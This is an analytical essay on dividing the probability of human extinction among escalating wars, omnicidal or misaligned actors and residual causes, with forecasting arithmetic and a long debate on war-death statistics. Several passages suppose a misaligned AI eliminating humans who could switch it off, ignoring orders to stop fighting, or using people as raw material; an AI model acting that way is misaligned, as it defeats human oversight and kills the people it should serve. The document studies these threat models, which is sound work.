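# Splitting the probability of human extinction between ordinary escalation, unusual actors and residual causes

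## The outcome to be split and the three groups of causes

Human extinction is the death of all humans. Estimates of its probability usually give a single number and a date, such as a 1% chance by 2100. Researchers often split that number by cause, since preventing a nuclear war has little in common with deflecting an asteroid or catching a murderous cult. One such split is by who or what causes the extinction. It assigns part of the total to states and armed groups whose ordinary conflicts escalate, part to rare agents that want everyone dead or would accept it, and the rest to accidents, natural disasters and causes nobody thought to list.

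Before arguing about war or AI, anyone who makes or judges a split like this has to settle what counts as the outcome, by what date it must happen, and what the percentages are percentages of.

### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Many of the numbers in this field come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers recruited superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists who have accurately forecast short-run questions, roughly those that resolve within two years. Domain experts specialise in one of the risks, such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons. Neither group has a record on questions that resolve in 2100, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concede in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*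 that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall of the population below 5,000, which is slightly looser than the literal meaning. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history meets the five-year limit for a catastrophe. The median superforecaster put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%. The median domain expert gave 20% and 6%.

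Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A permanent dictatorship would count even if billions of people were alive under it. The exact definition is unsettled. In her survey *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks, among other things, whether to define the term by what humanity actually went on to lose (ex post) or by its prospects at the time (ex ante).

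Suppose that a war in 2060 and the famine after it leave 100,000 people alive, about one in 80,000 of today's population. If the deaths come within five years, this easily counts as a catastrophe. It is not extinction, even on the tournament's looser definition, because the number of survivors is twenty times the threshold. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors manage to rebuild. It also depends on Greaves's question, because their prospects in 2061 might look hopeless and their descendants might still recover. A forecaster who gives such a war a 2% chance therefore adds 2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, next to nothing to that of extinction, and anything from 0 to 2 points to that of existential catastrophe.

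"Next to nothing" assumes that the survivors last. According to an article in Scientific American, a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez is similarly hopeful about survival after a collapse of food, water and power systems. She expects stored goods to sustain some people for between a year and a decade, and several tens of millions to survive afterwards by farming, hunting and gathering. But her scenario begins with billions alive, so it is only weak evidence that 100,000 scattered people would survive.

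A commenter on Vasco Grilo's Effective Altruism Forum post *Can a war cause human extinction?* argues that losing 99% of humanity at once is far more likely than losing everyone at once. He adds that the survivors would be exposed to local disasters, so the last human may well die of something ordinary. Grilo accepts that one disaster makes the next more likely, but replies that two disasters will still tend to be less likely than one, and that the risk of the first is often a good proxy for the overall risk.

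Each cause's share also depends on which outcome is being split. In the comments on another of Grilo's posts, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter agrees that nuclear war has little chance of killing everyone directly. He thinks most of its existential risk is indirect, through wrecked international cooperation, the release of other weapons, or a permanent tyranny among the winners. Grilo objected that near-term extinction also leaves out most of the existential risk from AI. The reply was that, for AI, the risk of near-term extinction is much closer to the total existential risk. If that is right, war deserves a larger share of existential catastrophe than of extinction, and a split made for one outcome cannot simply be applied to the other.

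### Fixing the deadline

A probability of extinction means little without a date, because the chance can only grow as the period lengthens. Ord's well-known estimates cover existential catastrophe from 2021 to 2120, while the XPT's extinction forecasts stop at 2100, so comparing them directly mixes different outcomes and different periods.

To convert between periods, start from the chance of surviving. If the risk is r in each year, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the total risk R over the period is

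R = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which rearranges to r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

Grilo's post on war starts from an estimate by Stephen Clare, another writer on the forum, of a 0.95% chance that a war ends humanity over 77 years. The equivalent annual probability is 1 − (1 − 0.0095)^(1/77), or about 0.0124%. Over a century, this compounds to 1 − (1 − 0.000124)^100, or about 1.23%. Simple division gives almost the same result for risks this small, but not for large ones. An annual risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century, whereas multiplying it by 100 would give 100%.

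The same formula applies to the XPT forecasts. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counts 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100 and finds a median annual risk of 0.0287% among participants of all kinds who gave a figure above zero, or about 2.2% for the whole period. The 95th percentile of the annual figures is about 68,000 times the 5th.

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, but forecasters don't expect that for some causes. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.03% chance of causing extinction by 2050 and a 0.38% chance by 2100. At a constant annual rate, a 0.38% risk by 2100 would imply about 0.14% by 2050, so these forecasters expected most of the danger after 2050. The choice of end date therefore changes each cause's share of the risk as well as the total. Superforecasters rated extinction from nuclear war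 about a third as likely as extinction from AI by 2050, but only about a fifth as likely by 2100.

### Three groups of causes

*Ordinary escalation* is a conflict between states or armed groups with limited aims that grows until it threatens everyone. For example, two nuclear powers might fight over a strait, with each government throughout wanting only the strait and its own survival. The losing side uses a few warheads to force a ceasefire, the other side retaliates, allies join in, and within a week cities are burning on three continents.

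An *unusual actor* is an agent whose aims require or permit the death of everyone. It may be omnicidal, meaning that it wants to kill all humans, such as a small sect whose doctrine holds that humanity must end and that any survivors must be killed too. Or it may be a misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The word "permit" covers this second kind. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold by Kasirzadeh, a vastly capable system has the single goal of making paperclips. It might eliminate humans because they could switch it off, or because it has a use for the matter in their bodies. It bears them no malice, but its goal gives it no reason to leave anyone alive.

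The *residual* is the probability left after those two groups. It includes accidents: a virus studied for vaccine development could escape through a fault in the laboratory building and cause a worldwide outbreak. It also includes asteroids, volcanoes, combinations of failures, and causes that nobody has listed. Many cases are borderline, such as a state that builds a doomsday weapon as a deterrent, and need explicit rules.

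The causes are grouped by actor rather than by weapon because of the gap between a catastrophe and extinction. Scientific American calculates that a hypothetical disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To get down to the XPT's threshold of 5,000, more than 99% of those survivors would also have to die, and they would be the hardest people to reach. The article treats communities that cut themselves off from a spreading disease as the key limitation on any attempt to kill the remaining survivors, even by an AI.

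People with limited aims have no reason to kill the last survivors. A government at war wants its own population to live, usually wants territory and subjects, and gains nothing by hunting down islanders who took no part. Its military also tends to break down along with everything else. An agent that wants everyone dead does have a reason to continue, for years if necessary. The same nuclear warhead or pathogen therefore carries a different chance of extinction depending on who uses it, and the grouping is meant to capture that difference. An agent with this aim may still be unable to continue, as when a sect's members die in their own outbreak, which is one reason to estimate people and AI separately within this group.

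### The objection that nobody need intend it

A large enough accident or war might kill everyone without anyone intending it. If an impact or a nuclear war darkened the sky for long enough, harvests would fail even on remote islands that no army would bother to visit. The last survivors could therefore die either because an agent persisted in trying to kill them or because the physical effects of a disaster reached them.

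Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither hostility nor "an explicit intention to harm humanity". A misaligned system with no ill will still fits the grouping, because it already counts as an unusual actor. But their pathways also include organisational failure and competitive deployment, where there may be no human or machine whose aims allow for human extinction. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts unintentional cases in a separate class. It divides only the intentional cases by whether the intent to kill lay with a state, an institution, an individual or the AI.

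Kasirzadeh describes a slower route in her "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken political and economic systems until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. No single decision causes mass death. The collapse could leave a great many people alive, so a further step is needed to argue that it would lead to extinction.

The objection is sound but limited, and it is compatible with the split. Grouping by actor does not set the chance of extinction from war or accident to zero, and someone who finds the physical-reach argument convincing should assign higher probabilities to escalation and to the residual. The objection does rule out inferring, from the fact that only unusual actors *want* extinction, that they must account for nearly all of the probability. That conclusion would have to follow from the estimates.

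### Adding up the parts

Write Cᵢ for the event that cause i gets under way before the deadline, and Eᵢ for the event that everyone dies and the death of everyone counts under cause i. Then

P(extinction) = Σ P(Cᵢ) × P(Eᵢ | Cᵢ).

In words: for each cause, multiply the chance that it starts by the chance that it then kills everyone, and add up the results. The causes have to be mutually exclusive, in the sense that no extinction counts twice, and together they have to cover every way it could happen. A century can easily contain both a great war and a pandemic. The sum still holds as long as any one extinction goes under a single heading. (Causes that make each other more likely call for extra arithmetic when it comes to estimating the factors.)

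Here is the identity with invented figures, chosen only to show the working:

| Group | Chance it starts | Chance everyone dies, given a start | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary escalation | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 10% |
| Unusual actors | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | 75% |
| Residual | 10% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 15% |
| Total | | | 0.20% | 100% |

Escalation is by far the most likely cause in this table to start, but it has the smallest share of the total because so few of the wars would kill everyone. The forecaster also has to define "starts". If escalation starts with the first nuclear detonation, the probability that it starts is fairly large and the probability that it then causes extinction is tiny. If it starts only once a tenth of humanity is dead, the first probability is smaller and the second is larger. The product of the two should be the same under either definition,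 and if it isn't, one of the estimates was careless.

The last two columns hold different quantities. The product is an absolute probability, the chance that this cause ends humanity. The share is that chance divided by the total. They can move in opposite directions:

- Forecaster A: total 1%, misaligned AI 0.5%, so AI's share is 50%.
- Forecaster B: total 10%, misaligned AI 2%, so AI's share is 20%.

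B thinks AI is four times as dangerous as A does but gives it a smaller share of the total risk than A does, because B is also more worried about everything else. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in real forecasts, where participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Dividing by the total removes some of this general pessimism, so two people whose absolute estimates are far apart may be much closer on the split.

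The commenter who worried about fragile survivors told Grilo that he puts little weight on the absolute values and wants to know whether one risk stands out from the others. Grilo replied that relative figures are good enough for comparing ways to reduce extinction risk, but that if the total risk is low enough, it may be better to judge projects by another measure. The last column of the table would show the same 75% share whether the total was 0.2% or one in a billion, but those totals would justify very different amounts of effort.

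## Drawing the categories so that each case falls in exactly one

Some extinctions would fit more than one row of the last table. Suppose a cult bombs a capital city, the government blames a rival power, and the nuclear war that follows kills everyone. The cult wanted this outcome, which both governments dreaded, but all three had to act for it to happen. Whether this counts as escalation or as the work of an unusual actor depends on how the forecaster defined the categories.

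### By hazard or by actor

Most existing lists, such as Ord's and the one by the forecasting group Samotsvety, are organised mainly by hazard: nuclear weapons, pathogens, AI, asteroids. Such lists can show which dangers are likely to be large and which are likely to end in extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post, collects figures from the public forecasting site Metaculus. In September 2023 the site's forecasters gave nuclear war a 2.86% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and biotechnology a 1.52% chance. The two hazards were about equal for near-extinction, at 0.06% for nuclear war and 0.07% for biotechnology. Near-extinction here means losing at least 95% of humanity within 25 years, which could leave 400 million people alive. But the 0.07% doesn't show whether the forecasters were worried about careless laboratories, state weapons programmes or cults, which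 call for different precautions.

Hazards can also overlap, so the figures aren't mutually exclusive. A commenter on the post points out that a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 would both count. Metaculus has a second set of questions, about which cause will be responsible if a catastrophe occurs. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), AI stood at 30% and nuclear war at 26%. A later question by Tamay (2021) put "other risks" at 20.6%, alongside 10% for climate change or geoengineering and 9% for natural pandemics. Those five add up to 95.6%, which leaves less than 5% for biotechnology and nanotechnology together. This is hard to reconcile with the first set of figures, where biotechnology was more than half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe. The mismatch is not very surprising, because the snapshots come from different dates and different people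 answered each question (384 on AI, 33 on "other risks").

Grouping by actor and intent, as the biosecurity researcher Andrew Snyder-Beattie does, makes it possible to ask whether anyone would keep killing once most people were dead. It works badly where nobody in particular is responsible. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide harms from AI, gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that codes published descriptions of AI risks by who causes them and whether they do so on purpose, shows the same difficulty. The most common combination of actor and intent covers 68% of its entries on disinformation and surveillance, but only 32% of those on risks from many interacting AI systems.

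Critch and Russell first ask whether any unified group is accountable for the technology, and they give the cases with no such group their own category so that they are not left out. They add that a list can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids choosing a single category by describing each risk on seven dimensions, including intent, whether a human or an AI acts, and whether one agent or many are involved. This is a good way to describe a risk, but it is hard to use for dividing up a probability because the dimensions' values form 192 combinations, and I doubt that anyone could estimate the probability of extinction separately for each.

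### By stage: three failures in a row

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps enough survivors alive to recover. Extinction requires all three to fail, so the probability that a given risk ends humanity is

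p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. (A "catastrophe" here can be far smaller than the XPT's 10% of humanity.)

In the invented table, escalation had a 20% chance of starting (c) and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone after that. The formula splits the second figure again, for instance into g = 10% and e = 1%, so the product is still 0.02%. Halving any of the three factors halves the product to 0.01%, although this means cutting c by ten percentage points and e by only half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare relative changes and ask which factor they can halve the most times for the money. A factor close to 100% is usually a bad target. For example, a large asteroid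 impact would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe whatever the response, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards.

They recommend spending on all three layers when each has a decent chance of working, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This holds only for a fairly large budget, since a small one may run out before the next layer is worth funding. Their argument doesn't cover how to divide money between different risks, or interactions such as travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment.

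Stages cannot replace the other two kinds of category. Every extinction involves all three failures, so the risk cannot be divided into, say, 40% from failed response and 60% from failed resilience. The formula applies within each row of a split.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort risks by actor within the first stage, which gives different groupings from a list of hazards. They class a nuclear war that begins with a faulty early-warning system as an accident, and one that grows out of conventional fighting as a conflict. For the last stage they have a class called agency risk, in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody, so they treat intending harm separately from trying to leave no survivors. Terrorists who release an engineered virus are malicious at the first stage, but their attack is not an agency risk at the last, because the virus spreads by travelling with the people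 it infects.

### Critch and Tsimerman's five categories

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates. They start with the unintentional cases, then group the intentional ones by who meant to kill, in this order: states, institutions, individuals or small groups, and the AI itself.

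A single scenario can fit several categories, so a first-match rule puts each scenario only in the earliest category that fits. An AI-assisted massacre that a government and a private company planned together would count under states, because states come before institutions. The rule prevents double counting but doesn't establish that the state mattered more than the company.

They illustrate each category with a story:

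| Category | What happens | Does anyone want everyone dead, or accept it? | Place in the three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Machines come to dominate the economy and politics, farmland goes to solar panels, and people starve | No human aims at it; the machines' goals may allow it | Unusual actor if the machines' goals drive it, otherwise residual |
| States | Automated border defences answer each violation with a larger attack until the war is global | No | Ordinary escalation |
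| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip | No | Ordinary escalation |
| Individuals | Small groups plot to kill all humans and rehearse with AI in simulated worlds | Yes | Unusual actor |
| AI | AI systems win a war with human allies, then use the biosphere, people included, as raw material | Yes | Unusual actor |

The last two columns are not part of Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy. They show how much its division by intent differs from the division between ordinary and unusual actors. In two of the four intentional stories, nobody wants humanity to end, and the company even hopes to save its own staff. Critch and Tsimerman count these cases as intentional because someone meant to kill *some* people. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which the whole of a mass killing counts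 as murder if it was collateral damage from one intended murder.

That is a reasonable choice for assigning blame, and it may suit prevention as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly call a risk malicious if a small group means to do widespread damage, even if it doesn't mean to cause extinction. But in an estimate of extinction risk, almost every escalating war becomes an "intentional omnicide", because almost every war involves an intent to kill. A reader told that most of the probability is intentional might then conclude that most of it comes from people who want everyone dead, when it could all come from governments fighting over borders.

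The distinction matters to the calculation because an intent to kill someone makes a catastrophe more likely to start, while an intent to kill everyone also makes it more likely that the catastrophe, once started, causes human extinction.

### A rule for assigning cases

The three groups need a test for who counts as unusual. A workable test counts an agent as unusual if everyone's death would not defeat its own aims. A government that builds a doomsday weapon as a deterrent is an ordinary actor taking an appalling risk, because it built the weapon in order to survive. An omnicidal sect and Bostrom's paperclip maker are unusual, because they could achieve their aims even if everyone died.

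With that test, the forecaster asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Did an unusual actor do something that the extinction needed, or that would have caused it alone? If so, the case goes under unusual actors. Within that group, omnicidal people come before misaligned AI.
2. Did states or armed groups attack each other, and did the extinction need those attacks, or would they have caused it alone? If so, it goes under ordinary escalation.
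3. Everything else goes in the residual.

The words "or that would have caused it alone" cover the rare case in which two causes were each sufficient. If a war and a misaligned AI would each have killed everyone in the same year, neither was necessary for the extinction, and a rule based only on necessity would put the case in the residual category. The rule counts only acts that are part of the catastrophe itself, because otherwise it would also include distant causes such as the founding of the states at war.

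Unusual actors come first here because the split is meant to isolate the agents that might continue until humanity is extinct. Someone more interested in diplomacy could put escalation first, and the results would be just as consistent.

### Four border cases

*A state weapon escapes by accident.* A government develops a pathogen for war, a fault lets it out, and everyone dies. The case goes in the residual, even though the pathogen was meant as a weapon, because nobody attacked anybody and the outcome defeats the government's aims. If a rival mistakes the outbreak for an attack, and its retaliation kills people who would otherwise have survived, the answer to the second question is yes and the case moves to escalation. A nuclear war that starts with a false alarm also belongs under escalation, because the launch was a deliberate attack, though based on false information. Cotton-Barratt and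 colleagues would call it an accident. A forecaster who prefers their label must take false alarms out of the estimate for war before adding them to the residual.

When a terrorist act triggers a nuclear war, the category depends on the terrorists' motive. If they wanted independence for a province, they are an armed group with limited aims, and the case is escalation. If they wanted human extinction, and the war would not have happened without them, the case belongs to unusual actors, even though governments did nearly all the killing. Forecasters rarely know the motive in advance, but they can divide the probability between the two categories. If they think one in twenty such wars would be started by a group seeking human extinction, they assign 5% of the probability to unusual actors and 95% to escalation.

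*An AI gives a cult the means to cause extinction.* This case falls under unusual actors, where it could be counted under either people or AI. If the AI simply does what the cult asks, it has no aim of its own here, so the case goes under people. It also goes there if the AI has plans of its own, because people come before AI within the group, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's order. Expecting AI to make such attacks easier is therefore a reason to raise the estimate for omnicidal people, but not the one for misaligned AI.

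*An AI-run military escalates.* In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, governments write their red lines into drones, which enforce them. This counts as escalation because the drones are following instructions. If the system ignores an order to stop because fighting serves a goal nobody gave it, it is a misaligned AI and the case belongs in the first group. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a carelessly written instruction and an unintended goal could produce the same strikes. The story also weakens the argument that armies break down along with everything else, because these drones can keep fighting while the people they defend die out. A forecaster who expects automated armies should give a higher probability that an escalating war kills everyone, but still count the case as escalation.

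### How the order changes the shares

Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, applies a rule of this kind to his own forecast. He gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of an early, highly capable AI system and dies out as a result. He adds 50% for a slower process in which automated industries gradually stop serving humans, for a total of 85% by about 2050, which is far higher than the XPT medians. Some extinctions could involve both, if a loss of control led to the industrial takeover, and Critch counts those in the 35% because he thinks nobody could avert the outcome once control was lost.

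Critch doesn't say how large the overlap is. If it were 10 percentage points, counting the overlapping cases under the industrial process instead would change 35% and 50% to 25% and 60%. The total would still be 85%, and Critch's view of what might happen would be the same.

The same thing happens with the three groups. Suppose the 0.20% total in the earlier table consists of 0.11% from unusual actors without a war, 0.02% from wars without an unusual actor, 0.04% from cases that need both, and 0.03% from cases with neither. The 0.04% includes the cult that provokes a nuclear war and the misaligned AI that takes over an army's escalation.

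| Group | Unusual actors first | Share | Escalation first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual actors | 0.15% | 75% | 0.11% | 55% |
| Ordinary escalation | 0.02% | 10% | 0.06% | 30% |
| Residual | 0.03% | 15% | 0.03% | 15% |
| Total | 0.20% | 100% | 0.20% | 100% |

Escalation's share triples, from 0.02% to 0.06%, when it comes first in the order and so includes the mixed cases. A forecaster who used no order and counted the mixed cases in both groups would get 0.15% + 0.06% + 0.03% = 0.24%, which overstates the correct total of 0.20% by a fifth. The safest practice is to publish the 0.04% for mixed cases as a separate figure, so that readers who prefer the other order can reassign it.

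## Estimating extinction from wars that escalate

The invented table put ordinary escalation at 0.02%. To estimate the real figure, a forecaster can break the route from peace to extinction into links and ask how likely each one is once the links before it have happened:

P(extinction through war) = P(great-power war) × P(catastrophe | great-power war) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

The great powers are the handful of states with the strongest armed forces, and "catastrophe" again means an event that meets the XPT's 10% threshold. A nuclear war between lesser powers could also become a catastrophe, but it would need a separate chain. This chain leaves out such wars, so its total is a little too low.

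The figures below are illustrative. The middle estimates multiply to the same 0.02%, and the last column shows how much that probability changes when one link goes from its low to its high value and the other two stay at their middle estimates.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Range of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Catastrophe, given such a war | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.004% to 0.08% |
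| Extinction, given a catastrophe | 0.0001% | 1% | 10% | 0.000002% to 0.2% |

The probability of war has relatively little effect on this estimate. Raising it from 20% to 60% only triples the total, while the chance of extinction given a catastrophe can change the total by a factor of 100,000. Published estimates of extinction through war differ by much more than that.

### The chance of a great-power war

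Stephen Clare, whose 0.95% estimate Grilo set out to test, began with the historical rate. Great powers have fought each other about twice a century, which implies a 2% chance of such a war each year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without another one was 0.98^77, or 21%, so the long peace may have been luck. It may also have had causes, such as nuclear deterrence and trade. For that case, Clare assumed that the annual risk had fallen by four-fifths, to 0.4%, which raises the chance of 77 years of peace to 73%.

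Before counting the years of peace, he had 65% credence in the constant rate and 35% in the lower one. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by the chance of those years of peace under that rate, which gives 0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 0.14 for the constant rate and 0.35 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26 for the lower one. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these products become 35% and 65%. The constant rate implies a 79% chance of war in the next 77 years and the lower rate implies 27%, so the weighted average is 45%.

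Clare's estimate moved only to 55% when he started with 80% credence in the constant rate, and to 35% when he started with 40%. He later gave a 30–40% chance of a direct conflict before 2050. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave about half his figure for the century.

Gaps in the early data weaken the case for a constant rate of war. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no clear decline in conflict since 1816, but the dataset he used, Correlates of War, includes only 23 states for that year, while another includes 135. A commenter on Clare's estimate pointed out that the 23 were nearly all European, and that Europe had just entered an unusually peaceful few decades. The dataset may therefore miss a long-run fall in the global rate of war.

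### Extrapolating from past wars

Clare estimated the chance of extinction directly from the number of wars, using a statistical pattern in how many people wars kill. He didn't estimate the other two links separately.

The death tolls of wars follow a power law, in which the probability density of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. The chance that a war kills *at least* x people is then proportional to x^−(α−1). If α is 1.5, a war that kills at least ten times as many people is about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) less likely, whether the increase is from 1 million deaths to 10 million or from 800 million to 8 billion. In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Rani Martin reviewed seven works that fitted power laws to battle deaths and found values of α between 1.35 and 1.74. These values are low, so enormous wars are less rare than under most power laws.

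Braumoeller's version gives any war a 1 in 200 chance of about 30 million battle deaths. Eight billion deaths would be 267 times as many. With α at 1.5, a war of that size is about 16 times less likely, or roughly 1 in 3,300, which is close to the 3 in 10,000 that Braumoeller reports.

Clare doubled this to 0.06%, because wars kill civilians too. Wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths have broken out about once every two years. If that rate stays constant, there will be 38 or 39 more by the end of the century, with a 2.3% chance that one of them kills everyone. For the durable peace, he cut the number of wars by 80% and the chance per war by half, which gives 0.23%. He weighted the constant rate at 35% and the durable peace at 65% to get his estimate of 0.95%.

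A power law has no upper limit, so the probability of "at least 8 billion battle deaths" includes the probability of 80 billion. Nearly all of the probability that Clare assigned to extinction comes from death tolls larger than the human population, which are impossible. We can't tell from the data whether that probability should count toward extinction or toward much smaller wars.

The other problem is that different curves fit the same wars. Only two of the seven works that Clare and Martin reviewed tested any alternative to a power law, and in both, other long-tailed distributions also fitted. The curves are close together for wars up to the size of the Second World War, the deadliest in the record, which killed about 3% of humanity, but they are far apart for larger wars.

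### Grilo's many curves

Grilo started from the second problem. His first analysis used combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014, again from Correlates of War, and assumed that they made up half of all war deaths. He calculated the share of the world's population killed each year, kept the worst 10% of years, and fitted 111 types of distribution to them. The 100 best fits gave a median annual extinction risk of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

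His follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), uses the Conflict Catalog, a longer record that covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. Across the 111 types of distribution, the median risk was zero, but the 95th percentile was 5% a year. Grilo dismissed the 5% figure because humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000 at that rate. He put more weight on a simpler analysis, in which he fitted only power laws and kept raising the cut-off to leave fewer, deadlier years.

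| Data | Curve | Annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, deaths per war | Power law (Clare) | 1 in 8,100 |
| Correlates of War, worst 10% of years | Power law | 1 in 8,200 |
| The same years | Generalised Pareto | 0 |
| The same years | Median of the 100 best fits | 1 in 16 trillion |
| The same years | Mean of the 100 best fits | 1 in 760 |
| Conflict Catalog, worst 10% of years | Generalised Pareto | 1 in 2,900 |
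| Conflict Catalog, worst 48% of years | Power law | about 1 in 8,100 |
| Conflict Catalog, worst 22% of years | Power law | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Conflict Catalog, worst 5% of years | Power law | 1 in 110 billion |

The power law reproduces Clare's result almost exactly on Grilo's data, so the disagreement has little to do with whether one counts deaths by war or by year. It comes from the choice of curve and cut-off. The generalised Pareto, a family of curves that includes the power law but can also have a maximum, shows how unstable the results are. It rules out extinction on one dataset and gives nearly three times Clare's risk on the other. (Grilo thinks it is visibly a bad fit to the Conflict Catalog, although its fit statistic is slightly better than the power law's.)

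The last three rows are Grilo's best evidence. Deadlier years become rarer much faster once war deaths exceed about 0.1% of the population per year, so a power law fitted only to the worst years implies that extinction is almost impossible. He argues that the deadliest years are the most informative about even deadlier ones, and that 32 of them are enough for a reliable fit.

That last claim is doubtful. The worst years in the corrected data fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 points probably describe a single war. The correction, which accounts for missing records, also multiplies the reported deaths of that period roughly twelvefold. Without it, the worst years are those of the two world wars. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and supplied the correction, called it "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Aaron Clauset,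 a specialist in the statistics of conflict, also warned Grilo that the extreme end of a sample is the noisiest part and can appear to bend downwards even when the true distribution is a power law.

Extinction could also happen over several years of war rather than in a single year. Grilo prefers to measure annual deaths as a share of the population because births replace the dead during a long war. For example, the world's population grew by almost 5% during the Second World War. But a war that killed 90% of the remaining population every year would reduce 8 billion people to 800 in seven years, well below the XPT's threshold for extinction. A model that treats each year as independent greatly underestimates the probability of such a sequence, because a terrible year of war makes another one more likely.

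### What each side conceded

Clare replied that his own figures had been too high and that he should have allowed for more uncertainty about the model. He also thought Grilo's were too low. About a third of the Correlates of War data comes from before 1900, when the weapons that made the world wars possible did not yet exist, and he believed that nuclear weapons had since changed the distribution again. He doubted that anyone could look at today's arsenals and the rivalries between nuclear powers and conclude that they would lead to extinction only once in 16 trillion years.

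Grilo answered that weapons had also improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, with no clear upward trend in the share of humanity killed. He describes his figure as a prior, meaning a starting point drawn from history alone, and accepts that evidence about particular weapons could raise it. But raising it by enough orders of magnitude to matter would take extraordinary evidence.

Another commenter asked what the same method would show if applied to two centuries of asteroid deaths. It would make an impact that kills a billion people look practically impossible, even though the geological record shows that large impacts happen. Grilo replied that the worst year of war killed about 0.3% of humanity, so killing everyone would take a few hundred times as many deaths, whereas for asteroids it would take at least ten million times as many as in the worst year. War data therefore give a better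 basis for extrapolation, but a factor of a few hundred is still a long way to extrapolate.

Grilo's most telling point was that any of his fitted curves that gave an annual extinction risk as high as Clare's also gave at least a 14.8% chance of extinction once a war had killed 10% of humanity in a year. Clare thought this was high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be about ten times too large.

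### Averaging over models

Whether the median is the right summary of Grilo's curves matters more than any single fit, because the mean of the same 100 curves is about 20 billion times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to the mean. If ten models of the tail are equally plausible and the data can't separate them, each has a 10% chance of being right, and the overall probability is the average of what they predict:

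P(extinction) = Σ P(model j is right) × P(extinction | model j)

Suppose a forecaster has 10% credence in a model in which war has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and 90% credence in models in which the chance is almost zero. The overall probability is then about 10% × 0.1% = 0.01%, whether "almost zero" means one in a billion or one in a trillion. To get the total down to one in a million, the forecaster would have to be 99.9% sure that the pessimistic model is wrong. If the forecaster instead took the median of ten such models, only one of them pessimistic, the pessimistic estimate would not affect the result.

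Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same point about scientific risk assessments in general, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is far larger than the calculated probability, the calculation is a poor guide to the actual risk. A figure of 1 in 16 trillion is an extreme case, since nobody could be that confident in a curve fitted to two centuries of wars.

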